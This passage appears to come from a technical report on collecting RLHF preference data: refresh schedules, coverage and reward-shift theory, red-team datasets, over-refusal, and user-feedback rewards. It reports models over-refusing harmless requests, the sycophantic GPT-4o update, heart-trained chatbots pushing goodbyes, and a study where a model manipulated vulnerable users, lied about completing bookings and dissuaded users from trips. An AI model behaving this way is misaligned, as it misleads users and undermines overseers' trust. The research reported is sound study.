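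Asghari and colleagues instead draw 16 responses from the current policy and send raters the pair on which their reward model is most uncertain. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water is positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." This method helps only while the 16 responses still include substantively different answers. If the policy has stopped producing a kind of answer, it has to come from older versions of the policy or from other models.

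### Why fixed data need wider coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage using the probability that a policy writes a response, divided by the probability that the starting model, which supplied the judged responses, writes it. Global coverage means this ratio is at most some constant C for every response and every conceivable policy, so the starting model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model.

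They prove that DPO, which trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons, needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the starting model writes only the first two. Suppose it writes each of these half the time, and both have a true reward of 0. The best policy then stays at half and half. The policy that DPO trains implies a score for each response:

implied score = β × log(new probability / starting probability)

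With β at 0.1, a policy that writes each of the first two responses 45.2% of the time has an implied score of −0.01 for both, which is almost exactly right. But the other 9.5% of its output is now response 3, which no rater has seen and which could be gibberish or dangerous advice. The votes can't reveal the problem because they depend only on the difference between the first two scores, which is still zero. A policy that wrote response 3 90% of the time would fit the votes equally well.

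The starting model never writes response 3, so the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and the policy does infinitely badly on the objective DPO is supposed to optimize. DPO doesn't penalize this because it evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset. RLHF with a reward model generates responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them, so it penalizes response 3 as soon as the policy starts to write it. If all of the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy under RLHF has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, since the penalty for a larger divergence would exceed any possible gain in score. Partial coverage is therefore enough for RLHF, but only if the scores are limited, because an unlimited score for response 3 could outweigh any penalty.

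Real language models give almost every response some tiny probability, so the infinite penalty is an artifact of the example. But the guarantee for DPO weakens in proportion to C. If the rarest response has probability one in a trillion, C is a trillion and the guarantee is useless. The constant for RLHF is never larger than C and may be much smaller, although a rare response can still become far more common even when the KL divergence is limited.

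Song and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with an added KL penalty, computed on the policy's own unlabeled responses. On a summarization task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. "Online" in their title refers to fresh responses like these, which need no new human judgments. They use a theorem to explain why training on the policy's own responses helps, but it doesn't establish when a team should collect new judgments from its raters.

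Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend collecting new preferences in rounds. They point out that common methods are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data is spread evenly over all prompts and responses, which is hardly achievable because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. In experiments, their iterative version of DPO beat ordinary DPO.

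### Judging responses close to the current policy's

In February 2026, Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyzed how much reward model errors can grow when the policy changes. They call the mismatch between the judged data and the current policy's behavior reward shift, and prove that

average error on the current policy's responses ≤ C × typical error on the judged data

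Typical error here means root-mean-square error. C, a different constant from the one above, measures how far the current policy has moved from the judged data. It is the root mean square, over the judged data, of each example's probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the judged data. It equals 1 when the two distributions match.

Suppose 1% of the judged responses are long and elaborate, but the current policy writes half of its responses that way. If nothing else has changed, C is about 5, so a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could become an average error of up to 0.25 on the current policy's responses. If the team then collects new judgments until half of its data come from the current policy, C falls to about 1.15. The limit on the average error then falls to about 0.06, provided that the typical error stays the same. The typical error may change,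 however, because the new comparisons are between responses closer in quality.

Tang and colleagues conclude that collecting data closer to the current policy can reduce the error, but they don't derive how many labels to buy. Their definition of C does imply a limit. If a share s of the judged examples comes from the current policy, on the prompts it will face, C can't exceed 1/√s. This limit is 3.2 for a share of 10%, 2 for 25% and 1.4 for 50%, so the first judgments of current behavior lower it the most. If a team deploys four versions in equal shares for variety and trains only on those data, C stays at or below 2.

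They also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Collecting new responses to old prompts reduces only the second factor. If users have started asking about different things, the team has to collect new prompts as well.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of collection and training with a policy of 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters and labeled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, training the policy too far pushed its score from this simulated rater below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the policy moved equally far from its starting point. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization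 remained.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest or drawing a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of the advantage probably comes from quantity, since by the fourth round the full dataset was four times as large as the alternatives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that adding old data consistently improved learning from new preferences on a limited budget. Old data reduce the share of comparisons that come from the current policy, but they help the reward model recognize mediocre and bad responses.

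Keeping the old policy is riskier. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the last round's policy, it became over-optimized and did not recover, even with a newly trained reward model. Its average score from the simulated rater never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, though it discards earlier progress. Bai and colleagues also trained a new policy in each round. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, and larger reward models made it easier to build on earlier policies.

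### How a team can tell that its data are stale

The most direct check is to have raters compare the current policy with an earlier version. The reward model predicts a winning probability for each pair, and the team compares the average prediction with the actual win rate. Suppose the average prediction for the current policy is 80%, but it wins only 62% of 400 comparisons. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. For a chatbot, the policy should write its side of the whole conversation, since Bai and colleagues found that borrowed conversations can hide part of the problem.

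A reward model's accuracy can fall because the model is stale or because the responses have improved and are harder to tell apart. To distinguish these causes, the team should compare the reward model's accuracy with its confidence. If it gives its predicted winners an average chance of 68% and is right 67% of the time, the drop in accuracy comes from close comparisons. If it is right only 56% of the time with the same confidence, it needs new data.

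Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. When they tested it against human judgments of their own model's responses, its accuracy was 56%. A breakdown by task showed that it relied heavily on length. On their model's summaries, it agreed with people 72% of the time when they preferred the longer summary, but only 34% when they preferred the shorter one. On summaries from the same collection as its training data, the figures were 78% and 59%. Judgments of other models' responses can therefore be a poor match for a model even before its training begins.

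A team can spot some warning signs without collecting new labels. It can check whether the policy's scores have reached the top of the range in the judged data, where the reward model has seen few examples. In one of Anthropic's runs, the helpfulness scores stayed well within that range, while the harmlessness scores reached the upper end of theirs. A team can also check whether reward models trained on separate halves of the data start to score the policy's responses differently, although this can miss problems because both models may make the same mistakes.

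### When to collect again

A team should collect new judgments when raters stop confirming the predicted gains, or when it changes the starting model or the kinds of prompts it trains on. Pausing policy training in the meantime makes sense because Wolf and colleagues found that an over-optimized policy is hard to repair. If another round no longer improves the results with raters, the money is probably better spent on new prompts or rare topics.

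Developers rarely publish how often they refresh their data. NVIDIA collected more data for Nemotron 3 Ultra in response to failures in testing. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated collection as effective but expensive and slow.

Asghari and colleagues tested much shorter intervals in 2026. They compared collecting all the data from the starting model, retraining from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64. Both ways of refreshing the data did much better than collecting it all from the starting model. Shorter intervals help more, but retraining from scratch each time soon takes too much computation, so they made small updates instead. With earlier methods of this kind, performance had improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response prevented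 this.

Updating this often would be slow with human raters. The 20,000 comparisons in the main result make about 310 batches, so if raters took ten minutes per batch, the delays would add more than 50 hours to training. The experiment avoided this by using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as a simulated rater. That rater was itself trained on a fixed set of human judgments, so its judgments can also become less reliable as the policy changes. A team that refreshes its data this way therefore still needs people to check the simulated rater on the current policy's responses.

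## Using red teams to supply harmful cases

A reward model can learn to prefer a safe reply to a dangerous one only if raters have compared such replies, and ordinary traffic rarely produces such pairs. Suppose one prompt in 500 asks for harmful help, and the model gives it in one reply out of ten. A comparison is most informative when exactly one of the two replies is harmful, which happens for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of these prompts. A random list of 33,000 prompts, the same length as InstructGPT's, would yield about 12 such comparisons. A quota would add harmful prompts, but the model would still answer most of them safely.

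In red teaming, people or models try to draw harmful behavior out of a model, which produces more harmful prompts and replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 such attacks on Anthropic's models, about 35% of which the testers considered successful.

### Setting up the team

Anthropic hired 324 red teamers in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset largely reflects what a few dozen people thought to try. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none gave an age under 25 and only one identified as Hispanic or Latino. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template and changing a word or two.

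The team let testers choose which harms to probe, giving them a short list of example topics and encouraging them to pick subjects they could tolerate. This protected the testers, but it may also have kept them away from the most upsetting subjects. In a sample of the conversations, reviewers found fewer attacks about child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation than about discrimination or offensive language.

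Testers also steered the conversation, usually for one to four turns. A fixed list of prompts would have been easier to repeat but less revealing. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that showing a model examples of good behavior made it less toxic, but the examples made no clear difference when testers could adapt to each reply.

At each turn, testers saw two replies and marked the more harmful one. The instructions didn't define "harmful", and people disagreed about it. Three reviewers rated how well the attacks had succeeded in 1,000 of the conversations. Their agreement with one another and with the original tester was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

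### Marking the worse reply

Showing two replies gave testers twice as many chances to catch a harmful one, and continuing from the worse reply let them see how harmful a model's replies could become. The drawback appeared when Bai and colleagues trained on the data. Nearly all of their 44,000 harmlessness comparisons came from attacks on the first model, and none came from RLHF policies, although the team refreshed its helpfulness data weekly.

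Suppose a tester asks for help humiliating a coworker. One reply declines and offers to talk through the conflict, while the other suggests a cruel joke. The tester marks the joke as more harmful, so the reward model learns to prefer the refusal. But the conversation continues from the joke, so the tester never pushes back against the refusal, and the data contain no example of what a model should say after refusing. On the next turn, both replies follow a cruel joke, and the label records only which was less harmful.

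Early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. They based this on the scores in the previous section, where only the harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the judged range.

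Bai and colleagues' explanation is that harmlessness, as the testers' choices defined it, is easy to achieve. A policy only has to recognize a harmful request and give a reply such as "I can't answer that." If refusing is the least harmful reply, the policy can't learn to do better from more data of the same kind. They would have preferred what they call a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Their data contained no replies this sophisticated beyond the first turn.

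This explanation is plausible, but it wasn't tested by collecting a second dataset with the opposite instruction. The scores show that the policy had moved to the edge of the harmlessness data, which could also happen because refusing is easier to learn than helping.

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share that came from red teaming. A model trained only on helpfulness data scored well below chance, which is about 50%, on the harmlessness test, and a model trained only on red-team data did the same on the helpfulness test. This is probably because the more obliging reply usually wins in the helpfulness data and loses in the red-team data. Models trained on a mixture did well on both tests, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first classify the conversation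 and then apply the matching standard. If so, it might apply the red-team standard to a sensitive but innocent question and favor the more cautious reply.

To reduce the exaggerated replies, they trained the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This didn't change what the reward model had learned, and although there were fewer exaggerated replies, some persisted. For example, when asked who the most beautiful person is, a later model declined to answer because it was "just an AI assistant".

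Bai and colleagues recommend that in future projects, people mostly choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction. They tried something similar in early versions of the experiment, when testers attacked the model but picked the least harmful reply. Testers sometimes found it confusing to provoke bad behavior and then reward good behavior, and they often made errors. Bai and colleagues suggest that clearer instructions might help. A team could also divide the work, so that one person attacks and another picks the best reply.

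### What testers and harm lists leave out

Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers 20 tags for labeling the harms that the attacks covered. They drew the tags from published lists of harms, industry moderation guidelines, and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data, but reviewers still often chose "Other." If the team had assigned testers only the named categories, it might have collected few of the attacks tagged "Other," and the reward model would have had to extrapolate to them from other harms.

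Leaving the choice to testers created gaps too. The models had trained partly on Python code, but no tester asked them to write a harmful program. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. A list would make sure that someone tries the known harms, and free attacks could find others.

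Crowds are better at finding some harms than others. They know many ways people are cruel or dishonest, and attempts to elicit nonviolent unethical behavior, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often. But a tester who asks for instructions to make a weapon may not know whether the answer would work. The label may then favor a useless reply over a dangerous one because the useless reply sounds more alarming. Specialists can judge such replies, and they also think of different problems. When OpenAI had specialists test its image generator DALL·E 2, their categories of harm included copyright and trademarks, which Anthropic's work did not cover. Some of that difference comes from testing an image model.

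Automated methods produce many cases cheaply, but the range of cases depends on the source material. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) starts from harmful text written by people. A language model writes a prompt that the text could answer, and the text becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 then checks that the prompt is unsafe and writes the preferred response. This produced 10,254 pairs in four categories taken from OpenAI's moderation policy: hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activities. The variety within a category can be wide, as with the hate speech, which came from a collection that covers 42 groups of targets. But fraud, for example, is included only if it appears in the two Reddit forums that supplied the text on illegal activities.

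The preferred responses varied much less than the prompts. In a check of 200 pairs, 99% of the preferred responses were appropriate, but many were just the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." In a second version of the dataset, the researchers used that sentence for every prompt, including those about self-harm, where a person may need support. A model trained on either version became less harmful than one trained on human-labeled safety data, but a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing.

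Ganguli and colleagues left comparing manual and automated attacks to future work, so we can't tell from their results which finds a wider range of harms. An automated method that starts from human examples will tend to miss the kinds of harm those examples miss. It is most useful for adding variety within known categories, while experts and open-ended testing are better at finding new ones.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

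More recent experiments show the same problem in models trained directly on harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that three such models rejected more than 20% of prompts that only sounded toxic. Partway through training, they also refused about 10% of normal prompts. The paper attributes this to the way a change that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it represents similarly.

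*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of refusals to harmless wording in harmful prompts. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video" alongside the deception. If every training prompt with these phrases ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse the phrases themselves. Harmful intent and ordinary wording coincide in these prompts, which creates the same problem as when accuracy and flattery coincide.

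To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. A Llama model without safety training refused 4% of these cleaned-up prompts. After training only on harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of the cleaned-up prompts. It also refused 96% of loose rewordings that dropped many of the original details.

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 prompts made from the cleaned-up versions, and the choice of prompts mattered far more than their number.

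| Behavior of the Llama model | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary chat requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses school mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound harmful | 17% | Over 99% | 59% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples help because they differ from the harmful prompts mainly in intent, so the model can no longer use wording to decide when to refuse. But the model trained with them still refused far more harmless requests than it did before safety training, and it complied with more harmful ones than the version with general examples. A program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can miscount partial answers.

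Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward produced a similar pattern. On 100 harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, matched examples cut refusals from 67% to 18%, but they also raised compliance with harmful requests from 8% to 25%. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) changes the refusals themselves, training on longer ones that include the information needed to justify refusing. It also gives malicious examples different weights.

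### Rewarding safe, useful replies

A team that wants something better than a refusal has to decide who judges it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate replies to questions while imagining either an innocent or a malicious reason for asking. Among the replies that withheld something, participants most liked partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details. It reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. However, participants liked full compliance even more, whatever motive they imagined, so a developer who trained only on such ratings would reward harmful help.

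Existing reward models often had the opposite fault. When Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, partial compliance often ranked lowest among the ways of withholding help. They did not trace the cause, but it may be that raters seldom saw such replies, since the nine language models in the study rarely wrote them. The study's version of partial compliance is also deliberately vague and doesn't admit to leaving anything out, so a judge could reasonably mark it down.

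OpenAI changed its training in 2025 to reward useful replies that stay within its safety rules. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = h × s

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. Detailed instructions might be fully helpful but unsafe (h = 1, s = 0), so their reward is 0. A bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) gets 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might get 0.7 (h = 0.7, s = 1). A reward for safety alone would score the refusal and the overview equally. Helpfulness here includes explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, so a policy can still improve when it has to decline.

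The reward can only reinforce replies that the model writes, so OpenAI first trained the model on examples of direct answers, limited answers, and refusals that offer an alternative. It also changed the test in its policy on illicit behavior from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether a reply would make harm materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two models that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one trained to refuse. Outside reviewers compared them on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior taken from ChatGPT traffic. They rated 90% of the new model's replies as safe, against 87% of the other's, and found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the other's in 30%. When an AI grader judged replies to a wider set of prompts, safety improved most on requests that could serve either a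 legitimate or a harmful purpose. The new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

This is good evidence for the combination of the reward formula and the new examples and rules, but it doesn't isolate the formula's effect. The test prompts also came from users, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model handles people who attack it persistently.

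Anthropic's 2026 reports suggest that excessive refusal has become less common but still varies by subject. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of excessive refusal of any recent model, while keeping a high rate of harmless replies. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests. The company also uses separate classifiers to block cybersecurity misuse, and it was still trying to reduce their false alarms. A security engineer can therefore still have a legitimate request blocked, even if the model would have answered it.

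## Using reactions from ordinary users

Ordinary users ask for things they need, whereas red teamers are paid to invent requests. Some users react to the answers they get by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, adding a heart, copying the answer, or writing back to complain. Developers can collect these reactions in large numbers without paying anyone. Users can also find out whether the advice worked, while paid raters have to guess.

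### Turning a reaction into a label

A user usually sees one response to a prompt, so a thumbs-up labels that response without comparing it to another. The reward model then learns to predict how likely a response is to get a thumbs-up, instead of which of two responses a user would prefer.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on labels for single responses instead of comparisons. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labeled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs. However, every response in this test had a label, while real users leave most responses unlabeled.

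Developers can also use behavior that people don't intend as feedback, such as asking for a new answer or continuing the conversation. This behavior is plentiful but hard to interpret, because someone who keeps chatting may be enjoying the conversation or still waiting for a correct answer.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's responses, both in personal chats and in coding. When they like a response, they leave a heart 1% of the time in personal chats and 0.05% of the time in coding. They never leave one on a response they dislike. Hearts then appear on 0.8% of responses in personal chats and 0.04% in coding, a twentyfold difference even though users are equally satisfied with both.

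In this example, the lack of a heart is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction. Users like 79.8% of the personal-chat responses that they don't heart. A developer who labels every response without a heart as bad will mislabel most of them and teach the reward model that coding answers are twenty times less likely to be good than personal-chat answers.

That error does harm because the chance of a reaction depends partly on the response. If satisfied users leave a heart on 2% of friendly farewells and 0.5% of useful questions, a policy can get four times as many hearts by replacing useful questions with farewells, without making users any more satisfied. An error that affected all responses to a prompt equally would do little harm, because policy training mostly depends on which response scores higher.

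### Correcting for the chance of a reaction

The probability that a response gets any feedback is its propensity. For a signal that only satisfied users give, the relevant propensity is the probability that a satisfied user gives it, which in the example is 1% for personal chats and 0.05% for coding. Propensity weighting divides each reaction by this probability:

estimated satisfaction = average of (reaction / propensity)

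Here, reaction is 1 for a heart and 0 for no reaction. If 10,000 personal-chat responses get about 80 hearts, and each heart counts as 100 liked responses, the estimate is 8,000 liked responses, or 80%. If 10,000 coding responses get about 4 hearts, and each counts as 2,000, the estimate is also 80%. But coding responses will often get 2 or 6 hearts by chance, which would change the estimate to 40% or 120%. With a million coding responses, the typical error shrinks to about 4 percentage points.

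The method relies on several assumptions:

- The developer knows the propensities. If it believes the figure for coding is 0.1% when it is really 0.05%, its estimate of satisfaction falls to 40%.
- Every kind of response has some chance of a reaction. If nobody ever leaves a heart on a refusal, no weight can recover what users thought of refusals.
- A reaction means satisfaction, so there are no accidental taps or sarcastic hearts.
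- Within each kind of response, users who tend to react are as satisfied as those who don't. Otherwise the result describes only the people who react.

The propensities are the hardest part, because logs show only the product of satisfaction and propensity. A heart rate of 0.04% could equally come from 80% satisfaction with a propensity of 0.05% or from 4% satisfaction with a propensity of 1%. To tell these apart, a developer needs other information, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

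In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate both quantities from the logs. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to predict whether the user is satisfied and the other whether the user is the type to react in that situation. A reaction means both are true. Silence has three possible explanations: a satisfied user who doesn't react, a dissatisfied user who would have reacted to something better, and a dissatisfied user who wouldn't have reacted either way. The method uses the networks' current predictions to estimate the probability of each explanation for each silent response, updates the networks to fit those probabilities, and repeats. With accurate predictions, it would count a silent personal-chat response as 79.8% liked and 20.2% disliked.

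They prove that this gives the correct training objective on average if the probabilities of the explanations are correct. The proof doesn't show a developer how to get those probabilities. The formula uses only the product of the two networks' predictions, so swapping the two predictions would fit the logs equally well.

The researchers simulated sparse reactions from three public datasets with known labels. A reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, slightly more than the best of the other methods on each dataset. A standard version of propensity weighting, which also treated silence as dislike, did no better than making no correction on two of the three datasets. Policies trained with ImplicitRM's reward model were also safer. With one policy model, 93% of answers to a test set of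 harmful requests were safe, compared with 84% when the reward model treated silence as dislike.

These tests were easier than learning from real logs. In the simulation, the chance of a reaction depended on whether a response was good, but not on its subject or style, so the twentyfold gap in the example could not arise. Even in the sparsest setting, one in ten good responses received feedback.

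### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues used real reactions and did not correct for propensity. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a message to give it a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the AI. Users often left one when ending a conversation.

The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of responses that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who already like a product may react more, so the correlation doesn't show that earning hearts makes users stay.

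The team trained the reward model on a million messages, using the 10% with hearts as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced this bias. The team left it in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

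To test whether the scores predicted users' real behavior, the researchers compared the average score of each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. None of these versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that the predictions hold for a chatbot that has learned to exploit the reward model.

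The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. The heart reward was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users, and the team measured helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
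|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time. The 9.7% gain is less certain. Han and colleagues put it between 0.7% and 18.7%, but that range is probably too narrow because they treated every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

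Optimizing for hearts made the chatbot more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also made the chatbot try to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The strongest version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The team saw no obvious exploitation of the reward in the milder version, although that version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled.

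Another Meta team later decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a reward model trained on thumbs favored long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also tended to come at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that reward models could predict reactions by recognizing the use instead of judging the response. The reward models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

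Nie and colleagues therefore use annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They also predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but they use these predictions only to help rank candidate responses for the training data. The policy never trains directly against the predictions, which limits how far it can exploit their errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

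OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the model's training. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

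A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.14 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and training starts to favor it.

OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and says each change may have played a part. It thinks user feedback can favor agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly. Its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

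OpenAI's review before launch missed the problem. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the deployment tests measured it, and the instructions for hands-on testing did not mention it explicitly. Some expert testers still felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

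OpenAI launched the update despite expert testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call." The trial with users was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win immediate approval would tend to do well on it.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

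### Approval that comes too early

Users usually react before they know how advice turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, let the AI make value judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

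Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief because of the AI. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on its advice or judgment in ways that didn't reflect their values, and many of these users expressed regret. This suggests that users give lower ratings for harm only once they notice it. But people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

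The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had it pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such behavior. The responses it picked were problematic about as often as unselected ones. So it didn't favor problematic responses, as users' thumbs ratings apparently did, but it didn't reduce them either.

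A policy can also learn which users to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details in their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

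A 2% share of vulnerable users is enough because the model can treat users differently. Encouraging the vulnerable ones earns extra reward without reducing the reward from the other 98%. The behavior is also hard to find because a random check of 100 conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training.

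The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in a setting where the booking tool always failed, a chatbot that had previously lied about completing bookings learned instead to talk users out of the trip.

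No real people took part. The researchers wrote backgrounds suggesting that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the model also learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't say so. The experiment shows that this kind of feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users give such feedback. Paid raters are less exposed to this risk because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

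### Reading follow-up messages

Users' written replies can explain what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down leaves unclear, but most of them don't judge the previous response. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and had a language model classify them. About 82% expressed no feedback on the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers read some of the messages without feedback and found that 86% were new requests and the rest were related follow-up questions.

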